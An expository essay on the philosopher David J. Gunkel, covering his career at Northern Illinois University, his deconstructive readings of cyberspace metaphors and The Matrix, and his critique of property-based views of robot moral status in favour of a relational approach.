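# David J. Gunkel: from communication theory to the moral status of machines

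## Education and career at Northern Illinois University

David J. Gunkel (born 1962) is an American philosopher of technology who chairs the Department of Communication at Northern Illinois University (NIU), a public university in DeKalb, west of Chicago. Philosophers, lawyers and communication scholars read him mostly for his work on whether robots and AI systems can and should have moral or legal standing. He started working on that question in 2006, when, as he recalls, only a handful of people were studying it. His books are now a common reference for opponents as much as for allies.

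### Degrees and philosophical training

Gunkel graduated from the University of Wisconsin–Madison with a double major in philosophy and communication. He says in Byford and Gunkel's *Robot Rights with David Gunkel* (2020), an episode of the *Machine Ethics* podcast, that at eighteen he could not choose between media studies and philosophy, so he took both. His philosophy courses leaned towards environmental philosophy, which became useful to him years later when he began studying machines. After Wisconsin, he took an MA in philosophy at Loyola University Chicago and, in 1996, a doctorate at DePaul University, also in Chicago.

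Gunkel's DePaul dissertation, *The Face of Janus: Encyclopedia and the End of Philosophy* (1996), ranges well beyond Hegel, although biographical notes tend to describe it as a study of him. It begins with Diderot and d'Alembert, the editors of the French *Encyclopédie*, continues through Kant and Hegel, and ends with two twentieth-century French writers, Georges Bataille and Jacques Derrida. Hegel intended his own encyclopedia to set out the whole of philosophy as one connected system. Gunkel argues that such projects have two faces, like Janus, the Roman god of doorways, and sit on the boundary between philosophy and whatever philosophers consider outside it. He calls this a "janitorial structure", a pun on the Latin for doorkeeper. Computers play no part in the argument, but his later books take the same approach of finding something that sits awkwardly on a border and asking how it affects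 what lies on either side.

That move comes from continental philosophy, the field in which Gunkel trained. The term is used loosely, mainly by English speakers, for a German and French tradition that runs from Hegel through Edmund Husserl and Martin Heidegger to Emmanuel Levinas and Derrida. Most philosophy departments in the English-speaking world work in the other main style, analytic philosophy, where a typical paper isolates a problem, defines its terms and argues for an answer. Students of continental philosophy spend far more time on the history of a concept and on close reading of the texts through which it was passed down, and they learn to ask whether the problem makes sense as posed. They also learn methods such as phenomenology, founded by Husserl, which describes how things appear in experience before anyone has a theory of what they really are. Another is deconstruction, Derrida's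 method for showing that a paired opposition, such as person and thing, is untenable, without simply reversing it.

In the 2020 podcast, the host, Ben Byford, asked Gunkel what AI is, as he asks every guest. Gunkel declined to define it and instead gave a history of the words. "Robot" comes from Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.* and from a Slavic word for work, often forced work. "Artificial intelligence" was coined by academics who met for a workshop at Dartmouth College in the 1950s. Gunkel then described AI as less a technology than an ideology, a set of assumptions about what intelligence is, chiefly that people could manufacture it. This answer is of little help to someone who wants to know whether a particular program is intelligent, but more useful to someone who suspects that the question assumes its own conclusion. Much of the disagreement over Gunkel's work is between these two kinds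 of reader.

He doesn't fit the type entirely, though. CETE-P's *David J. Gunkel*, a profile from a Prague research centre for environmental and technology ethics, describes him as combining the argumentative style of an analytic philosopher with the continental concepts of phenomenology, deconstruction and Heidegger's "fundamental ontology", an inquiry into what it means for anything to be. That seems right, because in interviews he sorts the arguments for and against a position and takes them one at a time, unlike the style people complain about in Derrida.

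### Web development and working by hand

Gunkel paid for graduate school by building websites and internet applications. The timing was lucky, because the web was just taking off and companies needed people who could build for it. Nobody had yet worked out how to certify developers, so the early ones improvised. He likes to call graduate study the "bad habit" that programming paid for. He also thinks the work kept him attached to practical problems while his seminars drew him away from them.

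Gunkel gives a fuller account in *David Gunkel on robot rights* (2022), an interview for Sentience Institute, an American research group that studies how people come to extend moral concern to new kinds of beings. Doing the two jobs side by side, he noticed that programming and philosophy could help each other if somebody connected them. Programmers could draw on a long tradition of thought about knowledge and ethics, while computers could give philosophers new thought experiments and challenge their habit of treating human beings as the centre of everything. He says he made a career of philosophy because he turned out to be a better teacher than programmer.

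He kept programming anyway, and this led him to something close to a rule against writing about a technology he has never worked with. *Of Remixology* (2016), his book about making new works out of existing recordings, took a long time because he wanted to learn to DJ before he wrote it. When he turned to AI, he built a neural network, a program that learns from examples by adjusting the strengths of many small connections, then trained it on data and watched what it did. He told the interviewer Michael Dello-Iacovo that discussing machine learning without knowing how it works would feel "very dishonest". When a man on Twitter told Gunkel to shut up because he did not work in the field, Gunkel sent him the network's code, and he admits he enjoyed doing so.

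Gunkel's coding experience guards against one kind of basic mistake. Nobody who has trained even a small network will think its behaviour is a list of rules that someone typed in. But a network that one person can build is very different from a commercial language model, and coding can't show whether a machine can be wronged. Gunkel claims only that hands-on experience lets him speak with conviction and gives others a reason to listen. Others may still not listen. Dello-Iacovo, who has a doctorate in space science, replied that space scientists were sceptical when he raised ethical questions with them, despite his technical training, and Gunkel agreed that the pushback comes anyway.

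The ethics Gunkel went on to defend puts little weight on what happens inside a machine and a great deal on how people live with it. If that emphasis is right, the months at the DJ decks, spent learning what people do with a technology, may have prepared him better than the neural network did. The interview does not discuss this possibility.

### Posts and titles

The year NIU hired him is hard to determine. In October 2020 he told Byford that he had been there for more than twenty years, which suggests he arrived around 2000 or slightly earlier. Hachette Book Group's *David J. Gunkel*, the author's note for his first book, *Hacking Cyberspace* (2001), lists him as an assistant professor of communication technology, the usual entry rank for American academics seeking tenure. The note describes him as a specialist in computer-mediated communication and cyberspace and an award-winning multimedia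 designer, and does not mention robots.

By 2006 he was an associate professor. That year he won the university's Excellence in Undergraduate Teaching award, along with a scholar of foreign languages and a psychologist, according to *Ceremony recognizes faculty members* in the student newspaper, the *Northern Star*. His courses covered web design and programming, information and communication technology, and online culture. In the 2022 interview, he says he likes to start with films and other popular media that students already know, and to give them actual devices to handle. Otherwise, he argues, robots and AI remain something that happens at Google or Microsoft, outside the students' own world.

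Three years later, Gunkel received a larger teaching honour, a Presidential Teaching Professorship. According to Northern Illinois University's *Presidential Teaching Professors Award Recipients*, he was one of three people to hold it from 2009 to 2013, after which he became a Distinguished Teaching Professor. He was also a Presidential Research, Scholarship and Artistry Professor from 2021 to 2025, and then received the matching Distinguished title.

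NIU's presidential professorships are competitive four-year awards to people who already work there, unlike endowed chairs, which are posts funded by a donor's gift, usually for as long as the holder stays. For the teaching award, a committee recommends candidates and the university's president appoints them. Under the present rules in NIU's *Presidential Teaching Professors*, a candidate needs tenure, the rank of full professor and at least six years of service. If the same conditions applied in 2009, Gunkel was a full professor by then. The winner gets a permanent raise, a support budget and some time free of other duties. In return, according to NIU's *About the Presidential Teaching Professorship*, the winner spends the four years on improving instruction and gives a seminar for the university at the end. The title then changes permanently from "Presidential" to "Distinguished".

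The research award has similar terms. According to NIU's *About Presidential Research, Scholarship and Artistry Professorships*, it provides $5,000 on top of base salary, another $5,000 a year for research costs such as equipment, assistants or travel, and one semester's release from teaching and service over the four years. It is not renewable. The sums are modest, but the university ranks this professorship as its top recognition for research or artistry.

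The research professorship was also less likely than the teaching professorship for someone in Gunkel's position. NIU's *Past Presidential Research, Scholarship and Artistry Professors*, which goes back to 1982, lists many physicists, chemists and historians, but Gunkel is the only person from the Department of Communication. Five members of that department, including Gunkel, have held the teaching professorship. Only a handful of people at the university have held both.

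Gunkel most recently moved into administration. NIU's *Department of Communication* page listed him as acting chair in October 2025. By December he was listed as chair, and he still was in August 2026. An older staff profile that names Mehdi Semati as chair remains online. Outdated titles are common elsewhere too. For example, the Prague centre's profile lists Gunkel as a Presidential Teaching Professor, though he became a Distinguished Teaching Professor instead in 2013.

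He holds a second post in Poland. The University of Silesia's *Join us for a guest lecture by Professor David J. Gunkel* (2025), an October announcement, identifies him as associate professor of applied ethics at Łazarski University, a private university in Warsaw. The entry for him on Łazarski University's *David J. Gunkel* page has neither a title nor a date, so it is unclear when the appointment began. He knows Polish, and drew on it for Byford to explain the origin of the word "robot". He was also a visiting scholar at the Prague centre in May 2025.

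### Editing and public writing

Gunkel's editorial work follows the same two tracks as his education. He was a founding co-editor of the *International Journal of Žižek Studies*, a journal about the Slovenian philosopher Slavoj Žižek, who reads Hegel and Marx through the psychoanalysis of Jacques Lacan. He also became its managing editor and, according to NIU's *David Gunkel* profile, its web programmer, applying a trade he had practiced in graduate school. Gunkel's own *Biography*, from about 2020, also lists him as associate editor for continental philosophy at the journal *Philosophy & Technology* and as a co-founder of *Digital Game Studies*, a book series at Indiana University Press.

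That biography lists twelve books and more than 80 articles and chapters. NIU's more recent profile, *David J. Gunkel, Ph.D*, lists 19 books and over 115 articles, an increase of seven books since about 2020. He edited or co-wrote some of them.

He also records short commentaries for the local public radio station, Northern Public Radio, which lists them under *David Gunkel*. Several are about his professional subjects, such as deepfakes (faked recordings of real people) and the poor state of the tools teachers use to try to detect AI-written work. Others are about the snow days of his childhood and the connection between the heavy-metal band GWAR and Plutarch.

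## The early books on cyberspace and otherness

Gunkel was writing about the internet in the 1990s, when people had not yet agreed on what to compare it to. He wrote "Virtual Geographies" with Ann Hetzel Gunkel, and he also wrote "Lingua ex Machina", which is about machine translation, or translation by software. He reused "Lingua ex Machina" as a chapter title in *Hacking Cyberspace* (2001), with a subtitle that pairs computer-mediated communication with the Tower of Babel, the biblical story in which God stops a building project by giving the builders different languages. Much later, he wrote about machines that handle language again.

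*Hacking Cyberspace*, which has six chapters with Latin titles and an appendix called "Deconstruction for Dummies", is about metaphors. People in the 1990s spoke of an "information superhighway" and an "electronic frontier", and Gunkel argues that such phrases carry political assumptions that affect how people build and use the technology. A highway suggests public works and traffic rules, while a frontier suggests free land, so a legislator who pictures one will probably write different laws from a legislator who pictures the other.

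### Cyberspace as a new world

The first metaphor Gunkel critiques is the "new world", which is older than the internet. As he recounts in *Hacking Cyberspace*, the sociologist Charles Horton Cooley wrote in 1901 that the revolution in communication, meaning the telegraph and the telephone, had "made a new world for us". In 1962 the Canadian media theorist Marshall McLuhan extended the idea to every medium from the alphabet to radio. By July 1994 the metaphor was familiar enough for *Time* to title a special edition "The Strange New World of the Internet".

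Gunkel grants that the comparison is useful. It makes something nebulous feel familiar, and newcomers can take it as a warning that nobody has settled much yet and that the opportunities and dangers may both be large. It appeals to Americans in particular because it recalls pioneer stories that many of them learned to admire.

Gunkel objects that "discovery" sounds like a neutral act when it was an exercise of power, and that writers who use the word for computers also borrow the history of Columbus. Some writers made the comparison explicitly. Timothy Leary, the psychologist best known for promoting LSD, called Columbus the first cyberpunk. John Perry Barlow, a co-founder of the digital-rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, wrote in 1990 that Columbus was probably the last person to see "so much usable and unclaimed real estate" as the people then going online. But people already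 lived in the Americas, and the land looked unclaimed only to someone who ignored their claims. Mary Fuller and Henry Jenkins, two scholars whom Gunkel discusses at length, pointed out that popularizers adopted these heroic stories just as critics elsewhere were attacking them, around the five-hundredth anniversary of Columbus's landing.

Other writers had made part of Gunkel's argument before him. Simon Penny argued in 1994 that technology had always determined where the frontier lay. Europeans kept close to their coasts until they had better ships and navigation, and Americans secured the West with the steam locomotive, the telegraph and a new kind of bullet. Penny thought that once the land had run out and space colonies looked unlikely, technology itself became the territory to colonize. Gunkel finds this suggestive but complains that Penny never asks what follows from it. Fuller and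 Jenkins explore that question by comparing video games with the travel writing of Columbus, Walter Raleigh and John Smith. Ziauddin Sardar goes further and predicts that the West will treat cyberspace as it treated every other culture it found.

Nobody was living in cyberspace when the first enthusiasts arrived, which counts against that prediction. Any harm the metaphor does must come from something else, perhaps the idea that whoever gets there first may set the rules for everyone who comes later.

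Gunkel has a different worry, which is that these critics use the kind of metaphors they criticize. Fuller and Jenkins call their own essay an "exploratory attempt at charting" some possibilities, which is how explorers and mapmakers talk. Sardar's subtitle describes cyberspace as "the Darker Side of the West", and so relies on the ranking of light above dark that runs through the racism he is attacking. Gunkel thinks it is too quick to conclude that they contradict themselves, because that assumes they could have written in purely literal language, and he doubts that such a language exists. He draws on Derrida and on *Metaphors We Live By* (1980), in which George Lakoff and Mark Johnson argued that people's ordinary concepts are metaphorical. If that is right, a critic of metaphors has to use metaphors, and the best course is to do so knowingly and let the findings change how one writes.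 Gunkel's own chapter "embarks upon an exploration" in its second paragraph, and a few sentences later he writes that the metaphor "hardwires" cyberspace into a network of meanings.

The word "hacking" in the title fits this approach. A hacker works inside a system, using the parts already there, and gets it to do something its designers hadn't planned. Gunkel treats the vocabulary of cyberspace in much the same way. Readers who want a better metaphor to replace the frontier may be disappointed, but they will find it harder to use "frontier" as a plain description once they see that somebody chose the word and that they can ask why.

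### Deconstruction in two moves

The appendix on deconstruction traces the method to Derrida, who held that in the paired terms of Western philosophy, such as speech and writing, one term always ranks above the other, and the lower term counts as a defective version of the higher. He called this a "violent hierarchy" and answered it in two moves. The first overturns the ranking, but this changes little on its own because the pair survives with the other term on top. The second move therefore introduces a concept that fits neither side.

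In *The Matrix Reconsidered*, Gunkel (2008) applies this kind of criticism to a film. In *The Matrix* (1999), Neo lives in a computer simulation without knowing it, until a rebel named Morpheus offers him two pills. The blue pill will return him to the simulation and make him forget he had a choice, while the red pill will wake him in the real world, which is in ruins. Neo takes the red pill, and nearly everyone who writes about the film agrees with his choice.

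Gunkel finds the agreement suspicious. He traces it back some 2,400 years to Plato's *Phaedrus*, in which the Egyptian god Theuth presents his new invention, writing, as a drug that will improve memory. King Thamus replies that it will make people forgetful. Socrates tells this story to Phaedrus, who sides with truth against appearance, so Gunkel says Phaedrus in effect takes the red pill too.

A few philosophers have defended the blue pill. Russell Blackford asks whether Morpheus's crusade would still look so noble if the machines had given people a pleasant simulation and people had agreed to live in it. David Weberman argues that life in the simulation is better, and that Cypher, the traitor who wants to go back, is right. Gunkel doesn't count these defenses as the first move, because they recommend the simulation on the grounds that life there could be just as real as life outside. They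 still prefer the real to the fake and only dispute which world counts as real. A true reversal would prefer the deception as a deception. Gunkel finds one in Cypher, and another in Friedrich Nietzsche, who asked why anyone should want truth at any price when so much of life depends on illusion.

Gunkel also takes the second step of his argument from Nietzsche. In a short parable, Nietzsche abolishes the "true world" and then adds that the apparent world has gone with it, because a world can be merely apparent only by contrast with a true one. Gunkel applies this to the plot of *The Matrix*. Morpheus makes his offer inside the simulation, so both pills are simulated, and in the sequel Neo learns that the choice was part of the program. Gunkel suggests that Neo could have stood up and left without taking either pill.

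Leaving the room is weak advice for Neo, because he would still be inside the simulation, just as he would with the blue pill, although he would at least remember the offer. It isn't a new concept either, so the second move seems unfinished. Derrida's own reading of the *Phaedrus* goes further. Plato calls Theuth's drug a *pharmakon*, which can mean both a remedy and a poison, and Derrida used it as a term that neither side of the argument about writing can claim as its own. A reader who thinks of writing as a *pharmakon* no longer has to decide whether it is good or bad for memory in general.

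### Either/or thinking and the digital divide

People who debate information technology usually disagree about whether it does people good or harm. In *Thinking Otherwise* (2007), Gunkel examines how the two sides have set up the argument and what they both take for granted, without trying to decide who is right.

He had already shown what this involves in an article on the "digital divide", usually understood as the gap between people with and without access to computers and the internet. Gunkel (2003), in *Second thoughts*, accepts the survey data on unequal access but examines the phrase itself, beginning with its messy history. Larry Irving, the US official whose agency made it famous in a 1999 report, admitted, "I am certain I stole the term", but couldn't say from whom. A few years earlier, a *Los Angeles Times* reporter had used it for a difference of opinion between people who welcomed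 new technology and people who distrusted it. Vice-President Al Gore used it for inequality between schools, and engineers used it for phone networks that couldn't work together. In 1998 the *San Francisco Chronicle* applied it to hiring at 33 leading Silicon Valley firms, where about 4% of local staff were Black and 7% Latino, compared with 8% and 14% of the area's labour force.

Gunkel accepts all of these meanings because the use of the word has to change with the technology. He also argues that the problems are related but different. For example, wiring every school to the internet would not end discrimination in hiring.

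A common objection to dividing people into two groups is that access comes in degrees. The education researcher Mark Warschauer compared a professor in Los Angeles with a fast connection in her office, a student in Seoul who uses an internet café, and an activist in rural Indonesia who has no computer but whose colleagues download what she needs. Gunkel argues that replacing the divide with a scale leaves the worst part in place, because people at the bottom are still "have-nots", whom others describe by what they lack. The people with the most technology have made their own lives the standard, and everyone else is measured by how far they fall short of it.

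This argument is sharper than the usual complaint about oversimplification, but it has limits. A family that wants a connection and can't afford one does lack something, and avoiding saying so doesn't help them. Gunkel also wrote that the internet, unlike clean water, was of value to only a small fraction of the world's population. That was easier to defend in 2003 than it is now, when people in many countries need a connection to apply for a job or deal with a government office.

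His last criticism, of technological determinism, holds up better. Politicians who spoke of the divide tended to assume this theory, which says that technology drives social change. Gore told audiences that connecting everyone to knowledge was the key to "a lifetime of success". The 1999 report opened by calling the divide "one of America's leading economic and civil rights issues", though it closed more modestly. Yet the surveys behind such statements showed that income, race and where people lived strongly influenced who got online. Gunkel concludes that access looks more like a symptom of advantage than a cause. He adds that some people had chosen not to go online. In one survey, barely 20% of those who felt "left behind" in computing blamed the cost, while a third weren't interested. He also recalls that enthusiasts once expected the telegraph to hasten the kingdom of God and radio to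 bring equal education for all.

Gunkel says he isn't offering a solution. He thinks people can't stop sorting things into opposites, since deciding whether to do so is itself an either/or choice. Critics can only examine the limits of such pairs while still using them, a task they will never finish.

### Levinas and the computer as Other

Gunkel dislikes the word "have-nots" largely because people who use it treat others as incomplete versions of themselves. Emmanuel Levinas, a Lithuanian-born French philosopher, made the same complaint about Western philosophy as a whole. He argued that philosophers try to understand other people by fitting them into existing categories, and so lose whatever was different about them. He thought ethics begins before this sorting, when someone confronts us and calls for a response though we don't yet know who or what they are. Levinas called this someone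 the Other.

Deconstruction can show that a pair of terms is unfair to the lower one, but it doesn't explain why anybody should care. Levinas gives Gunkel a reason, which is that people are already responsible to whoever stands before them. In *Thinking Otherwise* (2007), Gunkel therefore looks for ways to respond to, and take responsibility for, the different forms of otherness that technology brings. In the last chapter, he asks whether a machine could be one of them.

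Two years later, *Beyond mediation* (Gunkel, 2009) explains how a computer could come to be in this position. It starts from a distinction that Robert Cathcart and Gary Gumpert made in 1985. People can communicate *through* a computer, as in email, or *with* a computer, as the other party. Almost all media scholars treated the computer as something people communicate through.

In the 1960s, groups of people began to share a large computer through separate terminals, and users and administrators, rather than manufacturers, wrote the first programs for sending one another messages. By the late 1970s, researchers were calling this kind of exchange "computer-mediated communication". The name suited the standard model of communication, in which a message travels from a sender through a channel to a receiver, with the computer as the channel. Gunkel argues that this model rests on the instrumental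 theory of technology, the view that a technology is a means people use for their own ends. He takes the theory from Martin Heidegger, who described it as what everyone supposedly knows. In 1996 the linguist Susan Herring defined the whole field as communication between human beings "via the instrumentality of computers".

This is good evidence for the thesis of *Hacking Cyberspace*, at least as it applies to scholars. Once a field's name defines the computer as a medium, anyone who wants to study conversation with a computer has to justify the topic first. It doesn't follow that a computer is an Other in Levinas's sense. A program can be the other party in a conversation without making an ethical demand on anyone, and Levinas had human beings in mind.

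### Reception and later uses of the method

*Review Of "Thinking Otherwise"* (2008), published in Choice, a magazine that advises academic libraries, recommended the book to undergraduates and general readers. The reviewer found it clear and accessible, and praised its "deeply responsible postmodernist perspective", but also thought that it "promises more than it delivers, perhaps necessarily so". Gunkel documents at great length how people are trapped in either/or thinking, then concludes that they can't get out. The reviewer thought his questions could at most rearrange the either/or pairs, which is "not a negligible accomplishment if done well". Gunkel's own statements about binary thinking support this view, and his Matrix article of the same year doesn't get much further, though rearranging a pair can matter a good deal to whoever was on its lower side.

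The reviewer's other objection is harder to answer. Gunkel had widened the word "machine" to cover sets of rules and instructions as well as physical things, and concluded that "moral philosophy has been and is mechanic". The reviewer replied that none of the great moral traditions in Western philosophy works like an algorithm, not even rule utilitarianism, the theory that people should follow the rules with the best overall consequences. Aristotle, for example, thought that good conduct depends on practical judgement, which no set of rules can replace.

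Gunkel kept the method and applied it to other subjects. The first was remixing, in *Of Remixology: Ethics and Aesthetics After Remix* (2016). The subject suits someone with his training, because people commonly rank an original above its copies, much as they rank the real above the virtual. He also applied the word to his own work in *Philosophical Remix*, where he writes that for most of his career he had explained himself in terms that were "arguably medieval, if not ancient". His method is named in the subtitle of *Gaming the System: Deconstructing Video Games, Game Studies and Virtual Worlds* (2018). Games had already given him evidence against the view that the virtual is merely unreal. In the Matrix article, he cites the economist Edward Castronova, who studied the online game *EverQuest* in 2001 and found that its players were earning the equivalent of about $3.42 an hour. Some 12,000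 people gave the game as their main place of residence.

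## The machine question and robot rights

The last chapter of *Thinking Otherwise* began as an article, "The Machine Question", which Gunkel published in 2006. In it, he asks whether a machine could be a moral agent, a being that can act rightly or wrongly and be held responsible for it, or a moral patient, a being that others can wrong. Most adults are both, while a dog is only a patient. As Gunkel explained to Sentience Institute, people blame the postman for kicking the dog but don't blame the dog for barking at the postman. Most researchers were working on machines as agents, so he turned to the question of whether machines could be patients.

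### From rivers to robots

Gunkel studied environmental philosophy as an undergraduate, which left him interested in how people divide the world into "who" and "what". A "who" counts morally, while a "what" is a resource. He told Byford that he saw the history of ethics as a long series of challenges to this division. Descartes had classed animals as resources, and Peter Singer and Tom Regan argued that they count morally. Environmental philosophers then argued the same for land and rivers, which feel nothing. Gunkel wondered whether artefacts might come next. The computer scientist J. Storrs Hall helped turn this into a research topic with an essay on ethics for machines, in which he remarked that people had never thought they had moral duties to their machines.

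A few people had considered robot rights before Gunkel, at least in passing. Harris (2022), in *The History of AI Rights Research*, quotes the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who warned in 1964 that the "civil rights of robots" might become a real problem sooner than anyone expected. Harris also found that people who wrote about the subject often seemed unaware of one another's work. Even so, 73 of the 256 publications by other people that Harris searched mentioned Gunkel.

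### The case against the properties approach

Gunkel expanded the article into a book, *The Machine Question: Critical Perspectives on AI, Robots, and Ethics* (2012), which won an award for the year's best single-authored book from the Communication Ethics Division of the National Communication Association, an American scholarly society. He mainly criticizes the properties approach, the view that moral status depends on a being's intrinsic properties. He finds a problem with each step of this approach, which involves choosing a property, such as consciousness or the ability to suffer, finding out which beings have it, and granting those beings moral status.

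Nobody has an agreed definition of consciousness, and Gunkel suspects the word now plays the role that "soul" once did. Pain is hardly easier to define. In Kellogg's *Do Machines Have Rights?*, a 2013 interview, he describes an essay in which the philosopher Daniel Dennett spends about twenty pages trying to design a computer that feels pain. Dennett gives up, and blames the concept of pain more than the engineering. This shows that the test is hard to state, but not that it is the wrong test, since doctors relieve pain every day without a finished theory of it.

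Even with good definitions, nobody can look inside another being to check whether it is suffering. Philosophers call this the problem of other minds. Gunkel's example is a Japanese robot used to train dental students. It cries out when they misuse the drill, and most of them take the cry for real pain. He argues that a dog owner has the same sort of evidence, a wince or a yelp. But a dog also has a nervous system much like ours and shares our ancestry, whereas we know that an engineer gave the robot its cry to train dentists. The example supports Gunkel's claim that suffering would be hard to detect in a machine, but it doesn't show that we have as little evidence of pain in dogs as in robots.

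Gunkel's remaining objection, taken from the environmental philosopher Thomas Birch, is that any widening of the moral circle is an exercise of power by the people already inside it. Mary Wollstonecraft had to address her case for women's rights to men, because only men could grant them. For centuries insiders also favoured tests they were sure to pass, such as reason or speech. The historical point is convincing, but the properties approach also produced exceptions. When Jeremy Bentham asked whether animals could suffer, he proposed a test that was inconvenient for nearly everyone who would apply it. Gunkel's alternative also leaves the decision with insiders. He told Sentience Institute that how robots fit into moral and legal systems is "entirely ours to decide".

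The philosopher Colin Allen reviewed *The Machine Question*, in which Gunkel accuses him and his co-author Wendell Wallach of an "investigative bait and switch" for raising the moral status of machines and then dropping it. Gunkel thinks it unrealistic that something could be a moral agent without also being a moral patient. Allen replies that one can be a good surgeon without ever having had an operation, and that Gunkel needs to show why morality is different. Engineers can meanwhile work on making machines behave acceptably without deciding what anyone owes the machines. Allen also complains that Gunkel leaves out roboticists such as Ronald Arkin, who proposed a control system meant to make battlefield robots less likely than soldiers to commit war crimes. Gunkel concedes that he has no practical advice and calls the questioning "irresolvable". Still, Allen credits him with connecting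 robot ethics to a much wider ethical discussion than anyone had before.

When Kellogg asked about military drones, Gunkel answered that armed forces keep using them although their missiles kill civilians, so they have already given the drone something like a right that outranks the right to life. This argument is poor because an air force values a drone as a weapon and will scrap it when a better model arrives. If the drone had a right to go on existing, somebody would have a duty not to scrap it, but nobody has that duty.

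### Four answers and a kicked robot dog

Some years later, Gunkel posted a photograph of himself on Twitter holding a sign that read "Robot Rights Now". He wanted to start a discussion, but the post divided people sharply, as he recalls in *2020: The Year of Robot Rights* (Gunkel, 2020). He discusses their reaction alongside what specialists had said about the idea. The roboticist Noel Sharkey had called it "a bit of a fairy tale", and the philosopher Luciano Floridi had called the debate "distracting and irresponsible" when there were pressing problems to deal with.

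In the lecture slides *The Other Question*, Gunkel (2019) replies that people who declare a question unthinkable seem to be protecting an orthodoxy. That reply works better against Sharkey than against Floridi, who was complaining about how scholars spend their time. Gunkel's own position is also more cautious than the sign suggested. Asked whether even one robot should have rights, Gunkel writes at the end of the 2020 essay, "I honestly can't answer that question."

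In *Robot Rights* (2018), which he describes as a massive literature review, Gunkel tries to find out why people disagree so strongly on the subject. He separates two questions that people often treat as one, whether robots *can* have rights and whether they *should*. Each can be answered yes or no, which gives four possible positions. The distinction comes from David Hume, who noticed that writers on morality move from what is to what ought to be without explaining the step.

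A real incident helps distinguish them. Engineers at Boston Dynamics, an American robotics company, kicked their four-legged robot Spot to show how well it kept its balance, and people who watched the video felt sorry for it. This raises the question of whether the engineers did anything wrong.

The computer ethicist Deborah Johnson would say that robots neither can nor should have rights. She argued in 2006 that computers will always be products of human decisions, however independently they come to behave. On her view, the kick is a stability test, and only the robot's owner could be a victim. Gunkel objects that this ignores how people respond to robots. In experiments, people find it hard to harm a sociable robot even after hearing that it is just like a toaster.

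The AI researcher Ben Goertzel thinks robots could have rights, and should have them once they are advanced enough. In 2002 he wrote that the programs of the time were too primitive for anyone to worry about, but that machines as intelligent as people would be a different matter. On this view, the engineers may kick Spot, but perhaps not the more advanced robots that follow it. Gunkel fairly calls this a decision not to decide. He also accuses people who hold this view of deriving an "ought" from an "is", the mistake Hume described. That charge is unfair, because anyone who believes it is wrong to hurt whatever can suffer already has an "ought" to start from, and only needs to find out whether Spot can suffer.

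The computer scientist Joanna Bryson argues that robots can have rights but should not. She accepts that society could define them as moral patients, and that engineers might even build some that met the usual requirements, but she sees nothing desirable in either. She would advise keeping Spot a thing that nobody can wrong. In an earlier paper she argued that robots should be slaves, meaning that they should serve people and have no claims of their own. Gunkel calls her position ascetic because it forbids people to make companions of their machines, and he thinks that talk of slaves makes a new kind of servitude respectable.

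Kate Darling, who studies the law and ethics of robots, takes the remaining position, that robots cannot have rights but should. She agrees that present robots are far less complex than animals, but people react to them somewhat as they react to animals. Darling therefore borrows Immanuel Kant's argument that a person who is cruel to animals becomes more callous towards people. By this reasoning, the engineers should stop kicking Spot for their own sake and that of anyone watching. Gunkel likes the attention to what people feel, but he objects that feelings are capricious and that this view makes robots matter only because of what happens to us.

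The scheme is useful, but "can" has two meanings. In the lecture, it refers to what robots are capable of being. In the Sentience Institute interview, Gunkel says that of course robots can have rights, because a legislature only has to pass a law. Under the second meaning, Darling belongs in the same category as Goertzel, and hardly anyone holds that robots cannot have rights. Bryson uses both meanings in the same passage.

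### The relational alternative

Gunkel rejects all four positions because each begins by deciding what a robot is. His relational approach, which he developed alongside the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh, begins with the encounter between person and robot. On this view, people respond to something before they classify it as a "who" or a "what". A viewer who winces at the video has already responded to Spot. Gunkel wants people to take responsibility for that response now, without waiting for proof that Spot has a mind, though this doesn't settle whether the engineers may kick it again.

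His best illustration comes from living dogs. Gunkel's grandfather raised German shorthaired pointers as gun dogs, and when one wouldn't hunt, he took it out back and shot it, as he would have thrown out a broken tool. Gunkel has a dog of the same breed, and his vet calls him a "pet parent". He told Byford that the dog hasn't changed since then, but people's relationship to it has. He expects our relationships with robots to change in the same way, probably before the robots themselves improve much.

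The story also shows a problem with one version of the theory. If a dog's moral status comes from how people treat it, the pointer that wouldn't hunt had none, and the grandfather did it no wrong. Most readers will think he wronged the dog because it could feel fear and pain. Gunkel can answer with Levinas, for whom the Other makes a demand on us whether or not we accept it. On this view, the dog made a demand on the grandfather, and he failed to respond to it. But this is a different theory from the one about changing customs, and Gunkel moves between the two.

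The philosopher Vincent C. Müller argued the opposite in 2021. He asked whether, if relationships give things moral status, a pencil would gain it because somebody cherished it. Gunkel does not seem to have published an answer about the pencil. Byford raised a related worry with Gunkel, that two people who have had different encounters with the same thing may reach different moral conclusions. Gunkel granted that this was a problem but also saw it as an opportunity, because people would have to talk through their differences. His reply describes how a community might decide whether the pencil has moral status, but does not explain what would make the decision right.

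Gunkel could say that a pencil, unlike Spot, never confronts anyone. That seems true, and the obvious explanation is that Spot walks about and staggers when somebody kicks it. These are properties of Spot, so the relational approach probably needs some properties, though only ones that anyone can observe.

### Which rights, and in whose law?

Gunkel thinks that much of the quarrel over robot rights comes from confusing them with human rights, as many people do when they picture robots voting. To clear this up, he uses the work of Wesley Hohfeld, an American jurist of the early twentieth century. Hohfeld divided rights into four kinds, and someone who owns a toaster has all four. She has a *claim* against other people, who have a duty not to take it. She has a *privilege* to use it, since she has no duty not to. She has the *power* to change its legal position by selling it. She also has an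 *immunity*, because her neighbour can't sell it for her.

A being can have one of these without the rest. In the 2020 essay, Gunkel mentions a proposal by the French lawyers Alain and Jérémy Bensoussan to give domestic robots a right to privacy, which would protect the data of the families who live with them. He told Sentience Institute that twelve US states had given delivery robots the rights of pedestrians to make clear who goes first at a crossing. None of those states had decided that the robots were persons.

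Whether these rights belong to the robots themselves depends on who can hold a right, and lawyers have two main theories of that. Will theory requires that the holder be able to assert the right. Interest theory is less strict and requires only that the right serve the holder's interests. Gunkel says that the debate between them has no resolution and that it's enough to see how each one frames the problem. But he also says that current technologies have no interests. It follows that a delivery robot meets neither requirement, and that its privilege at the crossing belongs to the company that runs it.

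*Person, Thing, Robot: A Moral and Legal Ontology for the 21st Century and Beyond* (2023) takes the argument further into law. Western legal systems inherited the Roman jurist Gaius's division of the world into persons, who can have rights, and things, which persons can own. When the European Parliament proposed in a 2017 resolution to give robots some aspects of legal personality, more than 250 experts signed a letter insisting that robots are tools. Gunkel points out that both sides assumed everything must be either a person or a thing. He thinks robots fit neither category, because calling them things ignores how people live with them and calling them persons credits them with far too much.

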